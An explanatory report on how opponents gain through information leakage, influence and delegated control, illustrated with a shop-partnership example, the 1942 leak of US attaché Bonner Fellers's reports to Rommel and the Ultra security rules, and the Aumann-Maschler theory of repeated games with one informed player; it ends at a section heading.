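# How an Adversary Profits Through You: Information, Influence and Delegated Control

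## Three ways an opponent can profit through you

An adversary is an agent whose interests oppose yours and that gains partly through what you know, do or permit. It can gain through three channels. In information leakage, the adversary learns something from you, by any means, and uses it for its own ends. In influence, it changes your decisions by changing what you observe, believe or expect. In delegated control, it uses power that you granted, or could have refused, over something you care about. Game theorists, economists, historians of intelligence and computer security researchers have written about these channels, under various names, and about the defences against them, which this report calls privacy, blinding and disempowerment.

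Suppose you own half of a small chain of bicycle shops, and the partner who owns the other half has quietly bought into a rival chain. You plan to bid £40,000 a year for the lease on a corner unit. Your partner reads the plan in a shared folder and the rival bids £41,000, which is a case of information leakage. A month later you ask him about a unit near the station. He knows the street stays busy all day, but he tells you it empties after the morning rush. You drop the idea and the rival moves in, so this time he has profited through influence. He can also sign alone on the firm's joint account, and he uses that signature to pay £3,000 for £2,000 worth of tyres from a supplier he partly owns. Here he profits through the control you delegated to him, without using your information or influencing your decisions.

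Privacy would have saved the corner unit, if you had kept the figure to yourself until the bidding closed. Disempowerment would have saved the tyre money, most simply through a rule that every payment needs two signatures. Blinding, which means blocking or ignoring information the adversary can shape, would have saved the station site, but only if you had another reason to want it.

Each of these blocks has a drawback. A partner who cannot see the bid cannot catch an arithmetic mistake in it. If he has run shops for twenty years, most of what he tells you about streets is probably true, and if you ignore him you lose that along with the lies. If every payment needs two signatures, suppliers wait while you are on holiday. The blocks also cannot replace one another, so requiring a second signature on payments does not protect the lease bid.

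### Where the list comes from

The list took this form in November 2025, in an exchange on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and decision-making. On 12 November the user habryka published *Paranoia* (2025), an essay on why decisions in many fields have got worse even though the people making them are better informed and better educated. It argues that competent adversaries have moved into those fields.

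The essay begins with the economist George Akerlof's market for "lemons", or defective used cars. Buyers cannot tell lemons from good cars, so they offer a price that reflects the average quality. Some owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, which lowers the average and the offers further. In the extreme case, only lemons are sold. Buyers can fix most of this by paying for an inspection, but the seller may also own the inspection business and the agency that certifies inspectors. In the essay, habryka knew of no clean solution for a world in which opponents predict how you will check on them and corrupt the check, but described three rough ones that people fall back on: blinding themselves to information, purging the untrustworthy, and becoming unpredictable.

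habryka's examples of blinding are the most concrete. A general who suspects that the enemy is feeding his spies false reports stops reading the reports. American courts keep a good deal of relevant evidence from juries, for fear that a clever lawyer will mislead them. Governments often accept only "official numbers" in an argument. Samuel Adams, a CIA analyst during the Vietnam War, ran into that last rule when he found what he took to be strong evidence that the United States faced about 600,000 opponents, more than twice the accepted figure. He proposed a more cautious 500,000. A deputy chief of the agency's research directorate told him that the directorate could not use the number because it was not official, and a conference in Saigon later settled on 299,000.

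A rule of that kind keeps out corrections as well as figures that interested parties have fudged. Since the military's own figure prevailed in Saigon, the rule gave no protection against fudging by the military. Blinding yourself to some sources only helps if the adversary has less influence over the sources you keep than over the ones you shut out.

In habryka's account, purging ranges from the American loyalty programme of 1947 to a new chief executive clearing out the staff of a dysfunctional organisation, but purging too hard can leave only the competent schemers. Unpredictability defends against an opponent who has worked out what you will do and prepared for it.

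A user called Unnamed objected in the comments that the essay gave no good reason for counting three strategies, and that "blinding" covered different things. When a source you distrust makes a claim, you can doubt it, test it by a method that does not rely on the source, or go somewhere else so that the claim no longer matters to you. For the shop near the station, that means disbelieving your partner, standing outside with a clicker to count pedestrians, or opening in another town. Counting takes only an afternoon and leaves you better informed than before, while moving to another town might cost more than the lie would have.

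habryka (2025), in *Diagonalization*, a second post four days after the first, called the question about the number three a reasonable one and answered it with a simplified model of an opponent who can predict you. In the comments under *Diagonalization* somebody, apparently Unnamed again, then counted the strategies in the two posts afresh and got five: blinding, privacy, disempowerment, vindictiveness and randomness.

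Purging is missing from that count because removing a person can serve several of these purposes at once. Dismissing a clerk who photographs documents stops a leak, and dismissing a manager who signs bad contracts takes away their control. The commenter thought disempowerment was the "least explicitly stated" of the five in habryka's posts and gave everyday examples, such as not sharing a bank account with the adversary, not putting them in charge of a department, and not accepting a deal in which they hold the legal rights and you have only a handshake agreement.

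The commenter then asked which of the five have to do with adversaries specifically. Vindictiveness and much of what is called randomness are ordinary game theory and appear in many other settings. Privacy, blinding and disempowerment seemed to follow from what it means to have an adversary at all. An adversary acts against your interests in a way that is entangled with you: "they are in some way using you". They may be using what you know, what you decide, or what you let them control, and each defence blocks one of these. This short argument rests on the meaning of a word, so it doesn't prove that the list is complete (deterrence is the obvious candidate for a fourth defence), and its value depends on how well it sorts real cases.

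### Harm, and gain through you

The argument depends on distinguishing opponents who profit through you from those who harm you in other ways. Somebody who throws a brick through your shop window harms you but gains nothing. A competitor across town who cuts prices harms you and gains, but that gain doesn't depend on your plans, your judgement or your signature. If you burned your files, stopped listening to everyone and closed the joint account, the competitor would still take your customers, and you would need better shops or lower prices to keep them.

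The partner's scheme, by contrast, yields nothing without what he learns from you, what he gets you to do and what you allow him to sign. A rough test is to ask how much an opponent would still gain if you had kept silent, not listened, or not granted the power. Most real opponents fall somewhere in between. The rival chain, for example, would compete with you anyway, and the partner only makes it a better competitor.

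One relationship can open all three channels, and so can a single part of it, such as the joint account. As a signatory, your partner can pay money out, which is the control you meant to give him. He can also read the statements, so he knows what you can afford to bid for a lease before you have written any plan. And because he chooses when payments leave the account, he affects the balance you see. If he pays three large invoices in the week you are thinking about the station site, the low balance may discourage you from bidding, even if he says nothing.

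The channels also strengthen one another. Once he has read your plans, he knows which advice would change your mind, and good advice on small matters may persuade you to raise his signing limit. Blocking one channel sometimes narrows another. If you take him off the account, he can no longer see the statements or sign for payments. Ending the partnership is the surest remedy because it closes all the channels at once, but you also lose whatever he honestly contributed. Purges in general spare you the work of finding out which channel the adversary was using, but you lose the benefits of all three.

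### Some terms from game theory

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* (2006) defines game theory as the study of how strategic interactions among rational players produce outcomes that perhaps none of them intended, where outcomes are judged by the players' own preferences. One small game is enough to introduce most of its vocabulary.

Suppose your partner also skims cash from the tills. Each evening he can take £300 from the busy shop or £100 from the quiet one. You have time to count one till, and if you count the one he has robbed, you get the money back. The table shows what he gains on a given evening.

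| | He robs the busy shop | He robs the quiet shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You count the busy shop's till | £0 | £100 |
| You count the quiet shop's till | £300 | £0 |

This game is zero-sum, so one player's gain is exactly the other's loss.

Maximin is the rule of choosing the action whose worst outcome is best. You could lose £300 a night if you always count the quiet shop's till, but at most £100 if you always count the busy shop's. The busy shop is therefore the maximin choice among fixed habits.

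You can do better with a mixed strategy, which means choosing among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose you count the busy shop's till with probability *q*. He then expects 100*q* pounds from robbing the quiet shop and 300(1 − *q*) pounds from robbing the busy one. He will rob whichever shop he expects more from, so you minimise the larger figure by making the two equal. They are both £75 when *q* = 3/4. If you visit the busy shop with probability 3/4 each evening, the most you can lose on average falls from £100 to £75. This is the maximin choice when mixed strategies are allowed.

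He can make the same calculation from his side. If he robs the quiet shop three times in four and the busy shop once in four, he averages £75 whatever you do. The two mixtures form an equilibrium, often called a Nash equilibrium after the mathematician John Nash. The encyclopedia article *Game Theory* informally defines this as a set of actions and beliefs in which each player's action is the best one given what that player believes about the others, and the beliefs are correct. In symbols, u*ᵢ*(σ\**ᵢ*, σ\*₋*ᵢ*) ≥ u*ᵢ*(σ*ᵢ*, σ\*₋*ᵢ*) for every alternative strategy σ*ᵢ*, where u*ᵢ* is player *i*'s payoff, σ\**ᵢ* is that player's equilibrium strategy and σ\*₋*ᵢ* is everyone else's. So if play ends up anywhere other than an equilibrium, somebody has chosen badly or misread the situation, and an adversary who works by influence tries to cause such a misreading.

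John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, if both players can randomise their choices, the highest expected payoff one player can guarantee equals the lowest to which the other can limit them. In the till game, that value is £75.

We can use the same game to work out how much a leak costs you. Your partner gains nothing from knowing that you visit the busy shop three evenings in four, because he still averages £75. But if he can see in your diary where you are going tonight, he robs the other shop, taking £100 on three evenings out of four and £300 on the fourth, an average of £150. That is double your earlier loss, and more than the £100 you would lose by counting the busy shop's till every night, which is your best reply once you discover the leak. So a private diary is worth £25 an evening to you if you would otherwise know that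 he reads it, and £75 if you would not.

Two more terms help describe influence. A prior is the probability you give to something before new evidence arrives, and a posterior is the probability you give it afterwards. Suppose your prior is 1/2 that the street by the station is good, meaning busy enough for a shop. Your partner warns you off every bad street, and also off half of the good ones, because his rival chain wants them. Out of 100 such streets, he warns you off 50 bad ones and 25 good ones, so the correct posterior that a street is good after a warning is 25/75, or one in three. If you think he is honest, you will put it at zero, and he profits from that error.

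If you ignored him altogether, your estimate would return to 1/2, which is also wrong. You would also lose his recommendations, which are completely reliable because under this policy he recommends only good streets. You do best to keep listening and discount his warnings by the right amount, but that requires knowing how often he lies, and he has every reason to keep you from finding out. If he warned you off every street, good or bad, the posterior would equal the prior, and you would lose nothing by ignoring him.

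Most of the conflicts that people care about are more like the partnership than the tills. In a strictly zero-sum game, you can't rely on your opponent to tell you anything helpful, so you lose nothing by ignoring him. But your partner still earns half of what the shops earn, so he wants some of what you want. He also knows things you need to know, and somebody has to sign for the tyres while you are away. Blocking an adversary does harm largely because you lose the benefits of this common ground and cut off honest people who use the same channel.

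### What to ask of a case

We can analyse a case of this kind by asking what flowed, who gained, what would have blocked the flow, and what would have been lost by blocking it. For the corner unit, the £40,000 figure passed from a shared folder to the rival chain, which gained the lease. A sealed bid would have prevented this, but a second person could not have checked the sums.

A leak that nobody has used has done no damage yet, and the person who carries information out is often not the one who profits. Your partner might have been an honest man with a careless habit of leaving the folder open on trains. The rival would still have won the lease, and a search for a traitor in the firm would have found nobody.

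The harm done by blocking a channel is the hardest of the four to establish. A loss through an open channel tends to leave a trace, such as a lost lease or a padded invoice. When you close a channel, you mostly lose advice and corrections, and these losses seldom appear in any record. Anyone who judges a defence after the fact is therefore likely to underestimate the harm it did.

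## An American attaché's reports read by Rommel, 1941–42

In the first half of 1942, Erwin Rommel, the German general commanding in the North African desert, learned a great deal about the opposing British army from Colonel Bonner Fellers, an American officer. Fellers was reporting to his own government and did not know that the Germans could read his messages.

Fellers had been US military attaché in Cairo since October 1940, more than a year before the United States entered the war. Washington wanted to know how the British fought and, later, how American tanks performed in the desert. The British wanted American support, so they let him go almost anywhere. He talked to officers at headquarters, read documents, visited the front and radioed long reports home in the Military Intelligence Code, called the Black Code after the colour of its binding.

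### From Cairo to Rommel's headquarters

Italian military intelligence had keys to almost every embassy in Rome. In September 1941 its men opened the American attaché's safe there, photographed the code book and put it back. Accounts differ on how the Germans got the code. Gershom Gorenberg, in New Lines Magazine's *The Espionage That Won — and Almost Lost — the War at El Alamein*, says the Italians had shared it by January 1942. HistoryNet credits German cryptanalysts with breaking it themselves, and RealClearHistory's *Intelligence Isn't Always Decisive* (2024) mentions tables that the Hungarians reportedly supplied in December 1941. The period is less in doubt. Hinsley (1992), the official historian of British wartime intelligence, says in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* that the Germans read the cipher from January to June 1942.

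A German station at Lauf, near Nuremberg, listened around the clock for radio messages from Cairo. The German intercept officer Wilhelm Flicke recalled in the CIA's *Lost Keys El Alamein* that Fellers's messages were easy to pick out because they opened with one of two standard addresses. According to HistoryNet, at best a report reached the cryptanalysts within an hour, they took another hour or two to read it, and Rommel had it a few hours after Fellers sent it. It was probably not always so quick, since Flicke wrote in one place that there was no delay and in another that there was a delay of two to three weeks from February until late May. A delay that long would make a list of tank positions nearly useless in a desert war, but would matter less for a report that the British could not attack before June.

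Fellers sent both kinds. Harold E. Raugh, a military historian and former US Army officer, gives dated examples. On 23 January 1942, Fellers reported that 270 aircraft were leaving North Africa for the Far East. Six days later, he reported the number and location of damaged British tanks and the readiness of units at the front. In early February, he described upcoming commando operations.

His most damaging report was probably the cable of 11 June, in which he told Washington that British sabotage units would attack aircraft on nine Axis airfields on the nights of 12 and 13 June, arriving by parachute and desert patrol. The British wanted those aircraft out of action because two convoys were about to sail for Malta, the besieged island from which they raided Rommel's supply ships. The Germans passed the warning on. At one airfield in Libya the defenders killed or captured a whole squad, and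 according to HistoryNet the raiders succeeded only where the warning had not arrived or the garrison had ignored or bungled it. If that is right, the contrast is good evidence that the raids failed because of the leak. Only two of the six merchant ships in the western convoy reached Malta, and the eastern convoy turned back. It is less clear how much the cable contributed to these losses, because Axis warships also attacked the convoys.

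The British lost men in the raids because the defenders acted on a true report. They had not made a bad decision about the raids. Fellers told Washington that the risk was slight compared with the possible gains, which was a fair estimate if the garrisons suspected nothing. The British had also not dealt with Rommel or believed anything he told them. Someone who has taken bad advice can later find the mistake in their own reasoning, but people reviewing the plans for these raids might have found nothing wrong.

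The British tried to protect themselves by telling Fellers less. In the spring of 1942, officers in Egypt received an order that restricted what they could say to him and explicitly forbade giving him the dates of planned operations. New Lines Magazine reports that the order had little or no effect. The historian John Ferris argues instead that the British were already keeping Fellers ignorant of their plans by the autumn of 1941, but this is hard to reconcile with the cable of 11 June, which gave dates, methods and the number of targets. Telling him nothing would also have put at risk the American goodwill and tanks that the British relied on. A better cipher would have protected the same secrets and let Fellers go on reporting, but somebody first had to discover that the old one was broken.

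### Finding the leak without revealing how

The British found out about the leak by reading German messages. The German forces enciphered their radio traffic with the Enigma machine, which they believed to be unbreakable, but codebreakers at Bletchley Park in England had been reading some of that traffic since 1940. On 24 April 1942 they deciphered a German air force message that said, citing a "particularly reliable source", that the British could not attack in Libya before June. Similar messages followed, with map positions of British units and details of minefields.

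Margaret Storey, a 24-year-old analyst, searched Axis traffic for signs that the enemy was reading British codes. She at first thought the source was a German agent well placed at British headquarters in Cairo. Then on 10 June Bletchley deciphered a long message in which the source described a visit to British units and called their training "inferior according to American ideas". Only an American was likely to put it that way, so either an American in Cairo was a traitor or the Germans were reading an American code.

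Churchill's file also points to a broken American cipher. According to History Commons, he queried a decrypt of 29 May about American complaints that the Royal Air Force was technically deficient. A signal from the Middle East suggested that the Germans had learned of the complaints in Washington or by breaking an American cipher, and the Chief of the Air Staff eventually told Churchill that the evidence for a broken cipher was clear.

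Persuading the Americans took several days. William Friedman, who headed the US Army's codebreaking service, replied that the attaché's code had already been replaced and that enemy agents were more likely to be the cause of the leak, but Fellers was still using the old code. Bletchley's director then sent Friedman the German warning about the airfields, which was almost a direct translation of Fellers's cable. On 16 June the head of MI6, the British foreign intelligence service, told Churchill that Washington had confirmed that the code had been broken. He added that if the leak continued under a new code, they would know for certain there was a traitor in Cairo.

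On 17 June the War Department wrote an order to change the code, but the commercial radio company that carried such messages failed to send it, and a week passed. New Lines Magazine's reconstruction dates the end of the source to 24 or 25 June, while Raugh and HistoryNet date it to 29 June.

Closing the leak was delicate because the British knew of it only from Enigma. Armies change their ciphers often, so the Germans would not learn much from a new code in Cairo. But a sudden change of plan hours after a German warning, or a public row over Fellers, might have made them ask how the British knew. If they had then replaced Enigma, the British would have lost far more than they saved. A year later, Britain and the United States addressed the problem in an agreement on sharing intelligence, which the US War Department (1943) approved in June. Each side had to tell the other without delay if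 it learned that one of the other's codes was compromised, and both had to consider any action "most carefully" to avoid exposing the source.

The head of MI6 knew about the leak at least ten days before the German radio play that some accounts suggest exposed it. The play, broadcast on 26 or 27 June, featured an American attaché in Cairo who gathered information for Washington.

### The rules for using Ultra

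Ultra was the British name for intelligence from the enemy's high-grade ciphers. The public learned of it mainly from a 1974 book by F. W. Winterbotham, a former officer. Three years later, in *The Historical Impact of Revealing the Ultra Secret*, the historian Harold Deutsch wrote that the book's survey of what Ultra had done was constructed essentially from memory. But the security rules survive in writing. The 1943 agreement includes the British version as an appendix, and *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, a later study for the United States Communications Intelligence Board, reprints the longer version of March 1944.

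Under the 1943 rules, normally only the officer commanding an army or air force, his personal representative and his senior intelligence and operations officers could see an Ultra message. They had to burn it as soon as they had acted on it. If a subordinate unit had to act, the commander turned the information into an ordinary order, which could never contain the exact time, date or place of an enemy operation that Ultra had revealed. Pilots could hear only details that reconnaissance or another source might have supplied. Nobody could attack a specific ship or land target known from Ultra unless aircraft or ground patrols had also reconnoitred it. A reconnaissance flight gave the enemy an explanation for the attack other than broken ciphers.

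The 1944 rules added a signed undertaking, lists of named recipients, and Special Liaison Units. These units were small teams that held the special ciphers and delivered the messages. The rules also advised against posting people who knew Ultra well where the enemy might capture them.

Both versions state that momentary tactical advantage is "not sufficient ground for taking any risk" of compromising the source. A local commander deciding alone would have had good reason to take such risks, because he would have gained from sinking a convoy on the strength of a decrypt, while the loss of Ultra would have hurt every front. Visibly using a secret helps reveal it, and game theorists later worked out how much of a secret a player should use.

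The British made substantial use of what they knew. Ultra guided their attacks on Rommel's supply ships, which destroyed 33 per cent of the cargo sent in the second half of August 1942 and 45 per cent in October, according to Hinsley. In the Atlantic, where American commanders at sea received submarine positions labelled as the product of radio direction-finding, the Germans decided that the Allies must have some new long-range detector. The USCIB study concluded that the rules had protected the source and still allowed the fullest use of it. The study came from inside the codebreaking establishment, but Hinsley's shipping figures make its conclusion believable.

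The secrecy did have drawbacks. Early in the war the British passed off their best decrypts as reports from secret agents. Brigadier John Tiltman, a senior British codebreaker, recalled that some readers knew the truth and used the reports properly, others guessed it and sometimes used them carelessly, and the unimaginative threw them away as the work of "untrustworthy scoundrels". The US congressional committee that investigated the attack on Pearl Harbor found a worse case, in which officials in Washington kept their reading of Japanese codes so secret that many policymakers never saw the most important information about Japan.

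The Germans were less careful with Fellers's reports. They sometimes translated them almost word for word and labelled them as coming from a good source. They sent them in a cipher they trusted, much as the British did with their own decrypts. If the Germans had broken the special Ultra ciphers, they too would have seen at once that the enemy was reading secret messages. But a paraphrase that left out the "American ideas" might have kept Storey looking for a spy for longer.

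### How much the leak mattered

Hans-Otto Behrendt, who served on Rommel's intelligence staff, wrote that the source had contributed "so decisively" to the German victories of early 1942. Raugh largely agrees, and thinks it highly probable that without it Rommel could not have driven the British back to within about 90 miles of Alexandria. Ferris concludes that the source "did not matter much because Rommel did not use it well", partly because he liked to lead from the front and could be out of radio contact with his headquarters for days. RealClearHistory agrees with Ferris and estimates that about 75 per cent of Fellers's messages were of real use, though this figure seems to be little more than a guess.

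The reports were not always accurate, either. Fellers later received a medal whose citation praised their "clarity and accuracy", but Ferris found that in the spring of 1942 Fellers had underestimated British armour by hundreds of tanks. F. W. von Mellenthin, another of Rommel's staff officers, admitted that the Germans might not have attacked when they did if they had known the true strength. They attacked on 26 May and won. Rommel may therefore have gained more from the underestimate than he would have from an accurate figure, which makes it harder to attribute the victory to the quality of his information.

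Rommel's advance stalled within days of the source falling silent, which also supports the case that the leak was decisive, but much else changed in the same few weeks. From early June Bletchley was reading the German army's keys with an average delay of 24 hours, down from at least a week. On 10 July Australian troops overran the field unit that had been intercepting British radio for Rommel, and by then his army was far ahead of its supplies. Hinsley treats the attaché's cipher as a boost to German field intelligence that was already better than the British, and he endorses the view of the British commander, Claude Auchinleck, that without Ultra Rommel "would certainly have got through to Cairo". The leak seems to have played a large part in the failure of the airfield raids, but its effect on the campaign is uncertain.

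The effect on Rommel's decision to invade Egypt is the hardest to judge. His orders were to stop at the border, and he had 44 tanks left. After he took the port of Tobruk in June, Fellers cabled that if Rommel meant to take the Nile Delta, "now is an opportune time", and Rommel soon learned the gist of the message. A month later, in *Alleged deciphering by Axis agents of telegram sent to Washington from Cairo*, State Department official Wilson (1942) forwarded an Italian intelligence officer's claim that a decoded telegram about weak British equipment had helped determine how far Rommel advanced. The claim dates from the time, but it reached Washington through a friend in the Vatican and two American diplomats.

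Rommel entered Egypt on 23 June and lost his source within days. At El Alamein he ran into a South African division he had not known was there. New Lines Magazine suggests that if the order to change the code had gone out on time, he might not have rushed there.

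## How much of a secret to use: repeated games with one informed player

Anyone who acts on a secret gives onlookers a chance to work it out, which is why the British limited what commanders could do with Ultra. Between 1966 and 1968 the mathematicians Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, later joined by Richard Stearns, built a theory of this problem for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. American and Soviet negotiators were meeting in Geneva round after round, and neither side knew how many weapons the other had. The Soviets might learn something about the American arsenal from a proposal in one round and use it in the next.

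For decades, other theorists often quoted the agency's reports but could hardly find them. In *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, a review of the 1995 book that finally printed the reports, Sorin recalled coming across their code numbers in 1978 and getting copies of three only because he happened to meet a colleague who had them.

### Three small games

In the simplest model, two players repeat the same zero-sum game many times. The game has two possible versions, a and b. Before the first round, chance picks version a with probability p. Both players know p, but only one learns which version was picked. In each round, the informed player chooses a row while the opponent chooses a column. Both then see these choices, but the opponent doesn't see the payoff, which could reveal the version, so the opponent can learn the secret only from the informed player's moves. Traders in an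 asset whose value comes out only at the end are in a similar position. Both players care about their average payoff over a long run.

Renault's survey *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* works through three examples with p = 1/2. The tables show the informed player's payoffs. I call the first example the disclosure game.

| Disclosure game | a, Left | a, Right | b, Left | b, Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
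| Top | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The informed player should play Top in version a and Bottom in version b. She then gets 0 in every round, the highest number in the table. The opponent knows the version after one round but can't use this to lower her payoff. If the informed player ignored the secret, her best plan would be to toss a fair coin between the rows, and she would lose 1/4 a round on average.

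In the silence game, the same open use of the secret fails.

| Silence game | a, Left | a, Right | b, Left | b, Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If she plays Top in a and Bottom in b, she averages 1/2 in the first round, because the opponent doesn't yet know which column to avoid. From the second round on he knows, and she gets nothing. If she ignores the secret and chooses her row by a fair coin toss every round, she averages 1/4 however long the game lasts, and no strategy guarantees her more in the long run.

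The hint game has a third column.

| Hint game | a, Left | a, Middle | a, Right | b, Left | b, Middle | b, Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

An opponent who knows the version can hold his loss to 0 by playing Middle in a and Left in b. So can an opponent who has learned nothing, by playing Right, where the payoffs of 2 and −2 cancel out. But the informed player can do much better by giving him a hint. In version a she picks Top with probability 3/4 and Bottom with probability 1/4, and in version b she reverses these probabilities. She then plays the row she picked for the rest of the game.

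If the opponent sees Top, his belief that the version is a rises from 1/2 to 3/4. He then loses an average of 3 a round by playing Left, 1 by playing Middle, and 3/4 × 2 − 1/4 × 2 = 1 by playing Right. If he sees Bottom, his belief falls to 1/4 and he is just as badly off, so she gets at least 1 a round either way. Right keeps his losses low only when he is unsure of the version, and Middle only when he is nearly certain it is a, so neither keeps them low at 3/4.

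| Long-run average at p = 1/2 | Ignore the secret | Use it fully | Best strategy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure game | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Silence game | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Hint game | 0 | 0 | 1 |

### The value of the secret as a curve

Aumann and Maschler found one rule that covers all three games. Let u(p) be the value of the game when the informed player ignores her secret. This is the value of the zero-sum game whose payoff matrix is the average of the two versions' matrices, with weight p on version a and 1 − p on version b. The graph of u is a valley in the disclosure game, where u(p) = −p(1 − p), and a hill in the silence game, where u(p) = p(1 − p). In the hint game u(p) is the smallest of 4p, 4(1 − p) and |4p − 2|, and its graph looks like the letter M, with peaks of height 1 at p = 1/4 and p = 3/4 and a dip to 0 at p = 1/2.

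Let Cav u be the smallest concave function that lies on or above u. Its graph is like a string pulled tight over the graph of u. Over the valley, the string runs flat at height 0. Over the hill, it follows the curve, and over the M, it runs flat from peak to peak at height 1. Aumann and Maschler proved that the long-run value of the repeated game is Cav u(p).

The first half of the proof rests on the splitting lemma. When the informed player's move depends on her secret, the opponent ends up with one of several posteriors. Their average, weighted by how often each occurs, is the prior, as it was with the partner's warnings about streets. The lemma is the converse, that the informed player can produce any set of posteriors whose weighted average is the prior p. To produce the posterior pₛ with probability λₛ, she sends the signal s in version k with probability λₛpₛ(k)/p(k), where p(k) and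 pₛ(k) are the probabilities of version k before and after the signal. In the hint game, she wants a posterior of 3/4 half the time, so in version a she plays Top with probability (1/2 × 3/4)/(1/2) = 3/4.

After splitting the opponent's belief, the informed player can ignore the rest of her secret and get u(pₛ) a round. Her average payoff is then the sum of λₛu(pₛ). By choosing the best split, she can guarantee at least Cav u(p), the highest such average.

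*Markov games with frequent actions and incomplete information* (2013) describes the lemma as a measure of how far an informed player can "manipulate" an uninformed one's belief. That makes a planned leak a form of influence too, even though it requires no lie. In the hint game, the opponent knows the informed player's strategy and updates his belief correctly, but he still loses 1 a round.

### Why she cannot get more

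The second half of the proof shows that the opponent can limit her to Cav u(p). By von Neumann's theorem, the value of a game of exactly T rounds is the most she can guarantee even if the opponent knows her mixed strategy in advance, so it is enough to find a good reply to each strategy she might use.

He can respond by updating his belief after every move and then playing the best strategy for the averaged game at his current belief, pₜ. She gets at most u(pₜ) in any round where her move doesn't depend on the secret. When it does, she may get more, but the excess is at most M times the average amount by which her move shifts his belief, where M is the largest absolute payoff in the matrices. This bound is the central step because it ties how much she uses the secret to how much she reveals.

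His belief can't keep shifting by large amounts. At every point, the average of his possible future beliefs equals his present one, and from this it follows that the expected squares of all the shifts in the probability of one version add up to at most p(1 − p). If we spread that fixed total over T rounds, the average shift per round is at most √(p(1 − p)/T). Meanwhile u(pₜ) is never above Cav u(pₜ), which averages at most Cav u(p) because the function is concave. Putting these together gives

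v_T(p) ≤ Cav u(p) + M · Σₖ √(p(k)(1 − p(k))) / √T,

where v_T(p) is the value of the T-round game per round. With two equally likely versions, the excess is at most M/√T. In the silence game, where M = 1, she can average at most 0.35 a round over 100 rounds and 0.26 over 10,000.

If nobody knows how long the game will last, the opponent can repeatedly play his best T-round strategy, forgetting everything after each block of T rounds. His average loss is then at most v_T(p), and by choosing a large enough T he can bring this bound as close to Cav u(p) as he likes.

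The opponent can also limit what he pays without knowing her strategy. Tomala (2021), in *Bayesian games, Repeated Games, Information Design and Persuasion*, describes a method based on a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. The opponent tracks the average amount he would have paid so far if the version were a, and the average if it were b. In the silence game, he tries to keep both at or below 1/4. When only one average is above 1/4, he plays as if that version were the true one until the average comes back down. When both are above 1/4, he weights each version by how far its average exceeds that level. Because he never tries to infer her intentions, she can't gain by bluffing.

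### How much privacy to buy

In the silence game, the informed player should protect her secret and never act on it. In the long run she gains nothing from knowing which version is being played, since she would also average 1/4 if nobody had told her. But if a spy told the opponent, her average would drop to 0.

In the disclosure game, a spy would do her no harm, but she would lose 1/4 a round by following a strict rule against acting on the secret. In the hint game, she loses 1 a round under such a rule, as much as from a complete leak. So perfect secrecy isn't always the safe choice, and someone who counts only the damage from leaks will miss the losses from leaving the secret unused.

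How much the informed player should reveal also depends on what the opponent already believes. If the hint game began with p = 3/4, she would already be at one of the peaks and should reveal nothing. Likewise, after the leak that earns her 1 a round from a prior of 1/2, she gains nothing by leaking again.

This is hard to apply in practice because the informed player needs a fairly good idea of the whole curve u, including what the opponent would do at beliefs he doesn't yet hold. To give the hint, she must also choose between Top and Bottom by a private lottery. If the opponent could see its odds, he would know the version at once.

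### Short games, changing secrets and other payoff rules

The theorem describes the long run, and the informed player's advantage per round never grows as the game gets longer. The silence game is worth 1/2 when played once, but only 1/4 per round in the long run. A player who expects the contest to end soon should therefore use her secret more freely.

A secret can be worth something in total even if its value per round shrinks to zero as the game gets longer. Renault gives an example in which Cav u is 0 everywhere, yet with p = 1/2 the informed player gains about 0.4/√T per round in a long game of T rounds. That adds up to about 4 points over 100 rounds and 40 over 10,000.

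Secrets that go out of date are also safer to use. Suppose that in the silence game the version stays the same from one round to the next with probability α, and otherwise switches, and that only the informed player sees it change. If α = 1, this is the original game, whose value is 1/4. For α between 1/2 and 2/3 the value is α/(4α − 1), which gives 2/5 at α = 2/3. At α = 1/2 each round is a fresh draw, so her move in one round reveals nothing about the version in the next, and she can keep collecting 1/2. The value is hard to find for α between 2/3 and 1, and Renault leaves the case α = 0.9 as a question for the reader.

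The players don't need to know the exact length of the game, because the strategies in the theorem are close to optimal in every game that is long enough. They don't need to know the exact level of patience either, at least in a related class of games, zero-sum games in which the players' moves can change the state of play. Neyman (2026) proved in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* that when such a game has finitely many states and actions, a single strategy stays nearly optimal across a range of similar time preferences.

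Some contests have no payoff per round to average. For example, a research programme may succeed only if breakthroughs come often enough over its whole life. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan, December 2025) extends the theory to payoffs that depend only on long-run behaviour, so changing any finite number of rounds does not affect them. The most the informed player can guarantee is still Cav u(p), and she still needs to disclose only once, at the start.

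The opponent's half of the theorem fails, though. In one example Cav u(p) is 1/4, but the opponent has no strategy that holds the informed player below 1/2. If she knows his strategy, she can behave identically in both versions of the game until she can tell from his moves which way he will settle, and only then use the secret. Waiting costs her nothing because early rounds don't count. He can no longer protect himself by keeping running averages, because there are no payoffs to average. The result doesn't cover discounted payoffs, which many economic models use and which give early rounds the most weight.

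### What the opponent sees and believes

If the opponent can't see her moves, the informed player can use more of her secret. In the silence game with hidden moves, she could play Top in a and Bottom in b every round and keep averaging 1/2. More generally, the opponent may see a blurred signal of each move. Sorin points out that using a secret is then different from revealing it, and that only revealing it matters. The theorem still holds if we redefine u as the most she can get from strategies that leave the opponent's belief unchanged, even if those strategies depend on the secret. A good cover story enlarges that set, as reconnaissance flights did for attacks guided by Ultra.

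The assumption that both players know the prior is harder to relax. To plan a hint, the informed player has to know where the opponent's belief starts, and a real adversary may have sources she has never heard of. This is probably the model's hardest assumption for an intelligence service to meet. Sorin and Shmuel Zamir studied a case in which the prior is drawn at random and shown only to the opponent, and then the version is drawn and shown only to the informed player. They found a game of this kind with no long-run value, meaning that the most she can guarantee is less than the least he can hold her to.

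### Several opponents, and secrets on both sides

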